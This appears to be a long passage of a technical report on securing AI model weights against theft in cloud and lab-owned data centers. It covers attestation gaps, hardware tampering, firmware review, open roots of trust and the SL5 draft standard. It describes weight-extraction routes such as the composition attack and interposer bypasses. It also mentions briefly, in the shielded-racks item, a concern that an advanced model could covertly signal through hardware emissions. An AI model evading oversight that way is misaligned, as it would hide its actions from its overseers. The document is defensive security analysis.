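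The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March version that would accept mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, or physical measures such as periodic audits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the bill would locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting.

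None of these measures is designed to read model weights. But a location check adds code, and any of it that runs in the confidential VM or the GPU's firmware becomes part of the TCB, so a lab should find out whether any does. The lab might also benefit if the operator shared the results, because the lab would then have evidence of a chip's location that comes partly from Nvidia.

### Why attestation does not cover the board

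A GPU's attestation report proves that the chip holds a key that Nvidia certified, but the report doesn't depend on the circuit board. If someone moved the GPU to a board with an extra chip beside the BMC, the key and the measurements would stay the same, so the broker would make the same decision.

A platform certificate covers part of this gap. It is a signed list of a server's parts, in a format defined by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. It works like this:

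1. At the factory, the server maker records the model and serial number of each listed part.
2. The maker signs the list and ties it to a key in the server's TPM.
3. When the server arrives, software checks the signature and asks the TPM to prove that it holds the key.
4. The software reads the serial numbers of the installed parts and compares them with the list.
5. After a repair, an authorized company signs a further certificate that records the change.

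In a 2022 guide, NIST demonstrated such checks on computers from several makers. They can reveal a swapped drive or network card, but a counterfeit part can report a copied serial number. Parts with their own identity keys are harder to imitate because the verifier can send them a fresh challenge. An added circuit that doesn't identify itself will not appear in the comparison.

To check a board for extra components, someone has to inspect it physically. An inspector can photograph or X-ray it and compare the images with those of a board known to be good. This can reveal an extra component, but not a change inside a chip.

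Specialists look for changes inside a chip by grinding it down and photographing its layers with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. In 2023 researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features. Current GPUs have much finer features, and a lab would need Nvidia's design files to make the comparison.

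| Change | Chip attestation | Platform certificate | Imaging | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake GPU without Nvidia's key | Detects | Usually detects | May detect | May detect |
| Another genuine GPU | Detects if the broker has a list | Detects | No | No |
| Swapped drive or network card | No | Detects unless the part copies a serial number | May detect | Rarely |
| Extra circuit on the board | No | No | Often detects | Rarely |
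| Backdoor inside a chip | No | No | Only by destroying the chip | Rarely |

Functional tests are poor at finding a hidden circuit because it can stay inactive until it receives a signal that the tester doesn't know. Tests miss even accidental faults. Guo and Tomlinson say that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests and later produce wrong results without warning.

A lab that rents a whole server may be able to do its own comparison of the parts with the platform certificate. A lab that rents a virtual machine normally can't reach the physical TPM or most of the parts, so it depends on the operator's results from that comparison. In either case, the lab should mark the chip maker and the foundry "trusted outright". It can mark the board "checked but still trusted" if someone it trusts has inspected the board.

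### How many units to test

Under control SR-5(2) of Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, organizations would test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them. The tests would check that memory isolation keeps the host out, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The control does not set a sample size.

The size matters a great deal. If k of N units are altered and a tester picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is roughly:

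P ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n / N)^k

Here d is the chance that the test reveals the change in an altered unit. For 10 altered units among 10,000:

| Units tested | Test always works (d = 1) | Test works half the time (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 40% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 94% |

If the test destroys the unit, 2,600 tests are out of the question. At a hypothetical $30,000 per GPU, they would cost $78 million.

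Sampling is even weaker against a thief who alters only one machine, which is enough to steal the weights. In the 500-server example, the lab would have to test 475 servers for a 95% chance of finding the altered one. Random sampling is therefore useful for catching a bad batch, but to catch targeted tampering the lab needs to check every server with a simpler method, such as photographs and platform certificates.

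The lab can also focus its tests on machines with a riskier history. If all 10 altered machines were among 500 that had passed through one repair depot, testing 130 of those 500 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lab should choose the serial numbers itself after delivery, since a dishonest operator could leave the altered machines out of the sample.

### Repair

Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If 5% of the example's 4,000 GPUs needed replacing each year, about four a week would leave the building, and four that the lab had never checked would arrive.

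Without power, a failed GPU loses the weights but keeps its identity key. If the chip's certificate is still on the broker's list, someone who extracts the key elsewhere can keep using it. The same applies to a CPU. A safe repair therefore follows a set order:

1. The lab shuts down its program on the server and removes the failed chip from the broker's list.
2. The operator cuts the power and replaces the part, with a lab representative watching if possible.
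3. The operator records what it removed and installed, and obtains an updated platform certificate.
4. The lab checks the new part and adds it to the list.

If the operator sends the whole server to a depot, the lab should treat it as a new delivery when it returns.

### Disposal

Disposal has gone wrong even at companies with strict legal duties. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth management business $35 million over its handling of old equipment. The bank had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. The movers sold thousands of devices, some still containing customers' data, and some ended up on an internet auction site.

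A lab that encrypts files before writing them to a drive can later make those files unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. Destroying the key doesn't protect cached copies that the lab's software wrote in plaintext. BMCs and network cards also have storage, which can hold passwords and settings.

An operator may be reluctant to promise to shred old machines because they can still have a high resale value. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old GPU, have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. The lab can accept resale of a working GPU if the lab removes the chip from the broker's list and the operator wipes the firmware storage.

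The supply chain part of the draft SL5 standard has no control for disposal. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare and expect organizations to keep most controls from existing standards. NIST's general catalog includes a disposal control, SR-12.

### What a tenant can get by contract

The contract can give the lab evidence and some control over what happens to parts:

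| Term | What the lab should ask for | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Component lists | A platform certificate for each server, updated after repairs, with the factory that made each board | Circuits that nobody listed |
| Witness rights | Permission to choose machines, watch deliveries and repairs, and have boards imaged | What happened before the server arrived |
| Failed parts | Destruction of drives, CPUs, GPUs and BMC storage, with serial numbers recorded and a lab witness | Whether someone copied a key before the part failed |
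| Suppliers | The same duties for server makers, carriers and repair companies | Whether a distant supplier complies |

Visits should come at short notice. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for allowing merely "periodic" audits, because whoever runs a site can move incriminating equipment beforehand if they know the date. A cluster operator could hide an altered server in the same way.

The duties for suppliers follow SR-3(3), another control in the draft SL5 standard, under which security requirements also apply to subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

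The lab may not get all of this. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have less bargaining power because few companies make AI hardware, and a tenant is one step further removed from those companies. Destroying failed parts also costs money, because a manufacturer may want a broken GPU back before replacing it under warranty. Server makers have long sold an option to keep failed drives. If no such option exists for GPUs, destroying 200 a year at $30,000 each would cost $6 million, and the operator will probably expect the lab to pay.

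## Open silicon and independent firmware review

A lab has to mark many components "trusted outright" because their makers keep the designs secret. Some makers now publish the design of a root of trust, and some pay outside experts to review firmware they keep secret.

### What an open root of trust publishes

Engineers describe a chip's logic in register-transfer-level code (RTL), which defines what the circuits store and calculate in each clock cycle. When a root of trust is open, its developers publish this code along with the boot code, firmware and tests, so anyone can look for flaws or run the design in a simulator. The main examples are OpenTitan, a separate security chip developed by Google and its partners, and Caliptra, a block that chipmakers build into their CPUs, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra.

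| Part | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Register-level design | Open | Open |
| Boot code and firmware | Open, except what an owner adds | Open |
| Tests | Open, including tests for physical attacks | Open |
| Layout and foundry process | Closed | Closed |
| Factory line that installs secret keys | Closed | Closed |
| Chip around the root of trust | None, as it is a separate chip | Usually closed |

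CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains Caliptra, leaves foundry integration, physical design and testing after manufacture out of its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). The chip maker also writes some of the code around the Caliptra block, including the drivers for TDISP, the standard that lets a GPU join the CPU's TEE (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*).

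### How Caliptra measures a chip

Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter. Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimeters, so on a chip that size Caliptra would be about 0.03% of the area. In its original arrangement, called passive mode, it works like this:

1. The chip's own boot code and Caliptra start when the power comes on.
2. The boot code passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures, records a hash and runs the firmware.
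3. The chip measures each further piece of its own firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it.
4. Caliptra signs the collected hashes when a verifier asks for them.

The third step depends on the chip maker's boot code, which is usually closed. Malicious boot code could send Caliptra an approved hash and run different code, and Caliptra would sign a false report. Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra itself authenticates the chip's firmware, but the surrounding hardware must still run the code that Caliptra checked.

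### Caliptra's keys and signatures

Caliptra derives its identity from a secret S, which the chip stores in fuses in encrypted form. In simplified form, with "mix" standing for a one-way function:

c₁ = mix(S, e)

c₂ = mix(c₁, hash(F₁), d, o)

c₃ = mix(c₂, hash(F₂))

Here e is a random value that the chip's owner can add, F₁ and F₂ are the first and second stages of Caliptra's firmware, d is the debug state and o is the owner's public key. Each result produces a key pair, and each key signs the next key's certificate. As on the H100, altered firmware produces a different key. The altered firmware cannot calculate the original key because Caliptra's boot code never reveals c₁.

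The value e partly protects against a maker that kept copies of the secrets it fused into its chips. The owner programs e after the chip arrives and registers the resulting key. Someone who copied S at the factory cannot calculate that key. CHIPS Alliance warns that the registration must withstand an attacker who already has S. The value e also doesn't help if someone reads the fuses later, for example during a repair.

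The owner of a rented server is normally its operator, so the lab would need to watch the operator program e and then add the new key's certificate to its broker's list. This would protect the lab against a stolen factory secret, but not against a maker that built a leak into the chip.

Both the chip's vendor and its owner must sign Caliptra's firmware. According to slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference, only the vendor writes the firmware, so the owner can approve or hold back an update but cannot substitute its own. The lab does not sign the firmware, but it can see from the attestation certificates whose owner key is in use.

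CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification, presented by engineers from Google and AMD, that lets operators and tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The specification's developers expect Caliptra to adopt it. If it does, a lab could recognize a device by a certificate the lab had issued, but the key would still be inside the maker's hardware.

### OpenTitan's owner and its laboratory tests

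OpenTitan's first chip, made by Nuvoton, can check the firmware of other chips on a board before they start. It derives keys in a similar chain, starting with a root secret and mixing in measurements of its boot code and each later stage. The owner has more control than with Caliptra. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) explains that a new owner can take over the chip and set its own update schedule without needing the maker's signature on each release.

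CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass the checks of a separate root-of-trust chip by placing an interposer on the wires to the firmware memory. A root of trust inside the processor is harder to bypass.

OpenTitan has had unusually thorough outside testing. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes experiments on finished chips that it ran with Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the project. Researchers exposed the silicon, measured signals that might reveal keys, and fired lasers at the circuits to cause errors. The published account does not list the weaknesses they found, but Jacob Kabakci writes in it that the work led to several hardening measures that benefit future chips. Nuvoton cannot change the circuits in chips it has already made. The test tools are public,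 so another laboratory can repeat the experiments.

### Which data center chips contain them

As of late 2026, OpenTitan in Chromebooks is the clearest example of either design in a finished product. In March, Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers later in the year. Fraunhofer AISEC describes that deployment as coming "soon" in one passage but refers to OpenTitan in servers in another, so a lab should ask Google which machines have it.

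CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to put Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, but doesn't name any products. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that every chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia would contain Caliptra. These are plans and forecasts, so the lab needs the maker to confirm that the exact processor it will rent has it.

Less is known about AI accelerators. Caliptra's intended uses include GPUs. Google's commitment covers its "own cloud chips", which could include TPUs, but Google does not name them. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, yet the H100's attestation depends on Nvidia's own closed design. A lab should assume that its accelerator's root of trust is closed unless the maker says otherwise.

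### The SAFE program

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data center designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program (SAFE) in 2023. The first approved reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. A device's maker hires a reviewer and shows it confidential documents and source code.

In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe three scopes of review, each including the previous one. Scope 1 covers flaws in a single component's code, Scope 2 the boundaries between components, and Scope 3 resistance to physical attacks. In one device, they found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment (TEE), which could have let an attacker who had compromised one exploit the other. In another, they quickly showed that deliberately causing hardware faults was a plausible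 way to bypass the firmware checks.

A SAFE reviewer writes a long private report and, if the device's maker asks, a short public one, but doesn't give the device a pass or fail. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* confirms that the maker can delay or refuse publication. A lab that finds no public report therefore can't tell whether the maker skipped the review or disliked the result.

The short report identifies the device and its firmware by hash, scores the remaining flaws and carries the reviewer's signature. A lab's key broker could use it as follows:

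1. The broker checks the device's attestation report in the usual way.
2. The broker checks the reviewer's signature on the short report.
3. The broker compares the firmware hashes in the two reports and rejects the device if they differ.
4. The broker rejects the device if the short report lists unfixed flaws that the lab has not agreed to accept.

The reviewer's hash and the device's hash must cover the same data. If the reviewer hashes a whole update file but the device measures only the part it loads, the maker has to supply a link between the two. The report format, CoRIM, is also unfinished. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) had reached draft 11 in July, while NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses draft 6. NVIDIA's files contain its own reference values for network devices, so they are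 not evidence of an outside review.

Each firmware release needs another review. In the 500-server example, the 15,000 images could be copies of six programs. If each program had four releases a year, the makers would need 24 reviews a year. IOActive expects follow-up reviews to take 75% to 90% less code-review effort than the first. On that estimate, the 24 reviews would take as much effort as 8 to 11 full reviews if each program had one full review and three follow-ups. IOActive sells these reviews, so it has an interest in making them look affordable.

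Public results for AI hardware are sparse. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) names AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a short report, for its MI300X GPU. Bryankel's claim that SAFE combined with attestation "removes trust in a single entity" is too strong for a lab protecting its weights. An independent reviewer makes it harder for a maker to hide bad firmware, but the lab must still trust the maker not to build a chip that reports false measurements.

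Caliptra has also been through a SAFE review. NCC Group (2023) audited it partly to ensure that nobody could silently drop a measurement.

In January 2026 OCP added SOLID, a set of security requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* lists requirements for firmware rollback protection and for a root of trust that measures firmware. The configuration chips on memory modules must be write-protected or cleared at every startup, which addresses the weakness that BadRAM exploits. Reviewers now check devices against these requirements, but a device that misses one can still complete a review if the reviewer explains whether it remains secure.

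### Open server firmware

Three projects cover different parts of a server's firmware:

| Project | What it replaces | What usually stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC | The BMC's firmware | The BMC chip and the server maker's additions |
| coreboot | Much of the board's boot firmware | Processor makers' setup code and security firmware |
| AMD openSIL | AMD's setup code for its processors | Security processor firmware and microcode |

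OpenBMC is more widely used in data centers than coreboot or openSIL. Coreboot is common in Chromebooks but less so in servers, where it often needs closed components from Intel or AMD. AMD announced openSIL in 2023, released early versions as a proof of concept, and aimed to use it in production from about 2026. A lab should ask whether the operator's boards run openSIL.

Products labeled "open" can still contain closed parts. A firmware review checklist from the Open Compute Project allows packages to include binary blobs, which are compiled programs supplied without source code.

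Open boot firmware alone would not have prevented Fabricked. SEV-SNP does not measure the boot firmware, so an operator could publish clean source code and install an altered version. Open code would help outsiders find the missing lock, but the lab would still need evidence of what the server was running.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. This lets reviewers check whether the hash a device reports matches the code they read. Intel, for example, publishes the source code of its TDX module with instructions for rebuilding it. Anyone comparing their own build with Intel's has to exclude Intel's signature, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

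People who read only the public source repository would have missed the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, because the attacker put the script that activated it only in the release packages. An engineer found the backdoor after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

BMC firmware is harder to check because makers sign the whole image at once. According to CHIPS Alliance, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed listing each software package separately in a public log and measuring it at startup. A reviewer could then recheck only the packages that changed.

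### Whether openness shrinks the TCB

Publishing a component's design does not remove the component from the TCB. A malicious Caliptra block could still sign false reports, even if thousands of people had read its RTL. What changes is the chance that someone finds a flaw. If each of k independent reviewers has a probability r of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

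If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 67% with five reviewers and 89% with ten. Adding reviewers does not change the size of the trusted computing base (TCB), and publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully.

Sharing a design can also add risk. If the CPU, GPU and network card all contained Caliptra, one flaw could affect all three, whereas separate designs would be less likely to share a flaw.

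Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave a stronger argument against relying on source code in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an altered compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program and adds the same alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so reviewers can't find it by reading the source of either program. Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the altered compiler, because they all get the same backdoored file.

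David A. Wheeler's reply, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler.

If the builds are deterministic and the suspect compiler came from that source, the files should match. Thompson's backdoor would make them differ unless the second compiler contained a matching one. The lab still has to trust that it doesn't, but an attacker would have to compromise two unrelated tools in compatible ways to avoid detection.

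Hardware has no equally practical test. Design software turns RTL into a physical layout, and a foundry turns the layout into a chip. Either could add a change that is not in the published code. A lab could not find such a change by comparing chips from two foundries, because the chips would not be identical, and destructive inspection covers only the chips it destroys. The engineer Andrew Huang has shown that infrared light can image some chips through the back without destroying them, but the resolution is better suited to checking large blocks than individual transistors. An inspector also needs the layout, which neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra publishes in full.

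Independent review, reproducible builds and inspection give the lab a reason to mark a component "checked but still trusted". They provide the strongest assurance against accidental flaws and a dishonest employee at the maker, and the weakest against a maker or foundry that alters the chips themselves.

### What to require in procurement

A lab has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another operator.

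| Requirement | What it adds | What the lab should check |
|---|---|---|
| A SAFE report for each device's firmware | An outside review of the code | The hash matches the installed version, and the scope includes isolation |
| Access to private findings | Details of unfixed flaws | The device maker agrees to disclose them under a confidentiality agreement |
| Caliptra or OpenTitan where available | A root of trust that outsiders can study | The exact chip contains it, and the maker has not changed the design |
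| A new identity value programmed on delivery | Protection against copied factory secrets | The lab witnesses the programming and registers the resulting key |
| OpenBMC with reproducible builds | A way to connect source code to the image | The operator supplies source code for its additions |

A separate audit could help with the third item. IOActive is approved to audit chips for use of the Caliptra trademark, and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt Caliptra's code unchanged.

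The lab probably has to write these terms itself. NVIDIA's security requirements for companies running its AI clouds include secure startup, TPMs and a SOC 2 audit of their security practices, but not an independent firmware review. Microsoft requires a SAFE review at least every 12 months for outside firmware that it signs, such as bootloaders. That rule does not cover the board maker's main boot firmware, which Fabricked altered.

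Even if a server met every term, large parts of it would remain unreviewed. SAFE and the open silicon projects do not certify the foundry's process or the factory line that installs keys, or check individual boards for extra circuits. Most of the GPU is also not closely inspected. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) suggests register-level review for roots of trust, security processors, encryption circuits and logic that handles long-term secrets, but does not list the matrix units and memory controllers that handle plaintext weights. SOLID's device types include servers, accelerators, network equipment and drives, but none clearly covers the NVLink switches inside a server, which carry plaintext on Hopper.

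## Whether a lab's own data center leaves less to trust

A lab has to trust many components only because the operator controls them. The lab could remove the operator by buying its own servers and putting them in its own building, but the chips, boards and most of the firmware would still come from the same makers.

### Four arrangements compared

This table names the parties that could expose the weights at each layer if the lab does not use a TEE:

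| Layer | Ordinary cloud | Dedicated bare metal in the operator's building | Lab's servers in colocation | Lab's own building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs and GPUs | Chip makers and foundry | Same | Same | Same |
| Boards, BMCs and firmware | Their makers; operator | Their makers; operator | Their makers; lab | Their makers; lab |
| Hypervisor | Operator | Lab, if it uses one | Lab, if it uses one | Lab, if it uses one |
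| Control plane and management network | Operator | Operator | Lab | Lab |
| Server repair | Operator and contractors | Operator and contractors | Lab and contractors | Lab and contractors |
| Doors, guards and building maintenance | Operator and contractors | Operator and contractors | Operator and contractors; lab, if it has a cage | Lab and contractors |
| Serving software | Lab and its suppliers | Same | Same | Same |

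Colocation makes the biggest change, because the lab takes over the BMCs, the management network and the control plane. Moving into its own building then changes only who has physical access. That still matters a great deal to a lab that fears the operator's leadership, because someone with physical access to a server can extract a CPU's attestation key for under $1,000.

Owning the data center looks less helpful when we count the organizations involved. Suppose seven companies supply the hardware: a CPU maker, a GPU maker, a foundry, a server maker, a BMC firmware supplier, and the makers of the network cards and drives. Three contractors guard the building, maintain it and repair the servers. The lab and the operator bring the total to 12, and owning the building removes only the operator. In the 500-server example, the lab must still trust all 5,000 CPUs and GPUs and all 15,000 firmware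 images.

Counting the companies a lab must trust understates the benefit of running its own data center, because the outside operator it removes is the one organization that could direct the contractors and hide what they did. A low count can also be misleading. A lab that rents Trainium accelerators from Amazon deals with fewer companies, but Amazon designs the accelerators, the Nitro Cards and the hypervisor and also runs the building, so it can reach almost everything.

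### What ownership removes and what it adds

A lab with its own data center no longer depends on an operator's promise about staff access, and nobody outside the lab can create machines or issue tokens in its name. The lab decides when to stop a server for an update. It can inspect boards on delivery, watch repairs and destroy failed parts without negotiating for the right. A government that wants access has to approach the lab or one of its contractors, whereas it could order a cloud company to help and forbid the company to tell the lab.

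In exchange, the lab gets new insiders, because the people who administer the BMCs, replace the GPUs and guard the doors now work for the lab or its contractors. Google runs its own data centers, yet one of its engineers left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gives as an example of how far the industry has to go. In May 2025 she informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centers nor the labs themselves secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. A lab at SL2 or SL3 that takes over from a large cloud may replace a stronger security team with a weaker one.

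Owning the data center also puts the key and the hardware under one management. On a rented server with a working trusted execution environment, the lab's engineers control the key and the operator's technicians control the hardware, so a thief may need help from both companies. In the lab's own building, one executive can direct both groups. The lab can require approval from two separate teams, but it then relies on its own internal rules, much as it would have relied on the operator's.

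A large cloud's work on hardware security is harder for a lab to replace. A lab that buys standard servers gets no equivalent of Amazon's Nitro Security Chip. The servers' BMCs have the poor security record described earlier, and the lab has to hire people who can test and patch them. It may also get fixes later, because chip makers tell large cloud providers about some flaws before making them public, and a lab with 500 servers may not get that early notice.

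### Who runs the sites that labs call their own

A company can own a data center without running it, or run one without owning it. The main AI developers had several kinds of arrangement in 2025:

| Developer | Site | Arrangement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its main data centers | Owned and ran them, with chips of its own design |
| xAI | Colossus, Memphis | Ran its own site |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture that owns the site; Meta leases it |
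| OpenAI | Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Crusoe built the site; Oracle supplied and ran the computers |
| Anthropic | Sites in Texas and New York | Announced a $50 billion plan to build them with Fluidstack |

Developers sign new deals often, so these entries are examples of the different forms and may not match current contracts.

Meta's arrangement shows why legal ownership is a poor guide to whom a lab must trust. An investment fund that owns most of a building has no obvious way to reach the servers, but a technician may have a key to the server room. Anthropic's case is less clear. Fluidstack builds and runs GPU clusters for other companies, and Anthropic said the new sites were custom built for its use. But this doesn't show who employs the technicians, administers the BMCs or controls the doors. If Fluidstack does all three, the sites belong in the table's bare-metal column, regardless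 of how Anthropic describes them.

A secure data center also protects only the copies of a model's weights inside it. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that the weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or site running the model. If Anthropic served the same model from its own site and from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, a thief could ignore Anthropic's site and try to steal the weights from one of the clouds.

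### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and her five co-authors belong to the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force. Its draft standard is the most detailed public account of a site meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists labs, data center operators and chip providers among the participants, and says that current best practice does not reach SL5. NIST (2026) put the standard on the program of a July workshop, along with a RAND standard for SL3.

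Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public's. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and it can use a state's infrastructure. The main intended user is a lab close to automating its own AI research.

The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit in one facility. It runs only tested and signed code, so researchers cannot open interactive sessions there and run their experiments in the outer network instead.

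Several physical and personnel rules surround the enclaves:

- **Shielded racks.** Electronics give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power, between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. The drafters also worry that an advanced model could send messages by controlling its hardware's emissions.
- **Two-person rule.** Only people with the highest of five vetting grades may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two approvals, at least one from someone with that grade.
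- **Protected cables.** Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area travels in hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted.

Current accelerators do not meet the standard. Besides the reliance on a CPU's TEE and the exclusion of physical attacks, Thiergart and colleagues identify a gap they call composition attacks, in which someone combines approved operations to extract data. Multiplying a weight matrix by a vector is a normal operation, and so is returning a result. But if a compromised host can choose the vector and see the raw output, it can use a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere:

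W · e_j = column j of W

Repeating this for every column reveals the whole matrix, even though every operation has a valid signature. An accelerator could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences of operations, as ASCEND-CC does. The lab could also merge many steps into one larger program and verify that the program cannot leak weights, alone or in combination with other programs. The lab can do this without the chip maker's help, but the software is harder to write.

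### Limits on outbound data

The standard's most unusual measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up S bytes, the limit is B bytes per second, and a thief can use a share f of it, the theft takes:

T = S / (f × B)

The limit works even if nobody detects the theft. For the 1 TB model in the earlier example, with the thief using the whole link (f = 1):

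| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 12.5 GB/s (an ordinary 100-gigabit link) | 80 seconds |
| 4 MB/s | 2.9 days |
| 40 kB/s | 289 days |
| 4 kB/s | 7.9 years |

Compressing the weights from eight bits to four would halve these times, at some cost in quality.

How low the limit can go depends on how much output the enclave must send. Suppose each of the 500 servers generates 2,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. Together they need 4 MB/s, enough to copy out the whole model in three days. A thief would have to hide the stolen data among real answers, and if it made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 289 days. For a large public service, then, much of the protection comes from monitoring rather than the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes models much larger than the outputs that must leave. They suggest sending out only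 a model's conclusions, without its intermediate reasoning, which suits internal research better than a commercial service.

Training across several sites would suffer most. Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The drafters speculate that some training could exchange its updates once a day on such drives, but they list the problem as an open question.

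Without a limit on outbound data, a malicious hypervisor or network card that reads the weights can send them out in minutes. The limit doesn't stop the component from reading the weights, but it leaves no fast way to send them over the network. The lab instead has to trust a simple device at the network boundary, the building's physical security, and the people who could carry out a drive. This helps only if the lab controls the device. In an ordinary cloud, the operator runs the network and could route data around the device.

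### Whether the standard requires ownership

None of the controls in version 0.1 requires the lab to own the site. They govern how someone builds it, what may connect to it and who may enter:

| Requirement | What it would mean in another company's building |
|---|---|
| No outside network connection | The operator cannot use its usual remote control plane |
| Only approved code in the enclave | The operator's monitoring programs need the lab's approval too |
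| Continuous walls, no windows, radio shielding | The landlord has to allow major construction |
| Highest vetting grade for unescorted entry | The operator's technicians need the same vetting, or an escort who has it |
| Interlocking doors at every entrance | The operator cannot keep a separate way in |

An ordinary cloud region fails almost every requirement in the table. A building that an operator runs for one lab could pass if the operator gave up remote access and agreed that its own staff would follow the lab's rules. The standard allows secure and ordinary areas in the same facility, so a lab could in principle control part of a building.

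Consistent with this, the Task Force's technical members include colocation providers, and Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, along with Clinton of Anthropic. Their involvement does not show that any existing site meets the standard.

A later version seems unlikely to add a rule about ownership, though it could, since version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. The drafters plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for clouds that hold information classified up to Secret, and commercial operators already run such clouds.

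Early decisions matter most because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A lab that signs a long lease on a building that cannot take shielding or extra walls may be unable to reach SL5 there, whoever owns the building.

### RAND's design for secure inference

The SL5 Network is for development, training and internal use, not for serving paying customers. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a lab could still serve a model to users at that security level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that it can, within narrow limits.

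RAND proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strict partitions and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. In an optical version, one end has a transmitter but no receiver. A partition that can only receive cannot leak anything back along the same link, even if an attacker controls all its software. Some path must still lead out because the model has to return answers, but the designers can concentrate their checks there.

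The protocols that govern exchanges between partitions are formally verified. RAND also wants formal methods for the other components that need the highest assurance, and it keeps features to a minimum throughout the design, from the overall concept to the circuits. Having fewer features helps keep the proofs manageable, which was the hard part of meeting Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor in 1972.

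These sites are severely restricted, with limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed in. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They planned a data center that could withstand attacks by a state, using STPA, a safety-engineering method that starts from the losses to avoid. They listed the steps the site had to perform, cut every unnecessary one, and set rules for the rest. Their design tolerates delays and interruptions, uses custom equipment with no networking, restricts what may enter, and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside".

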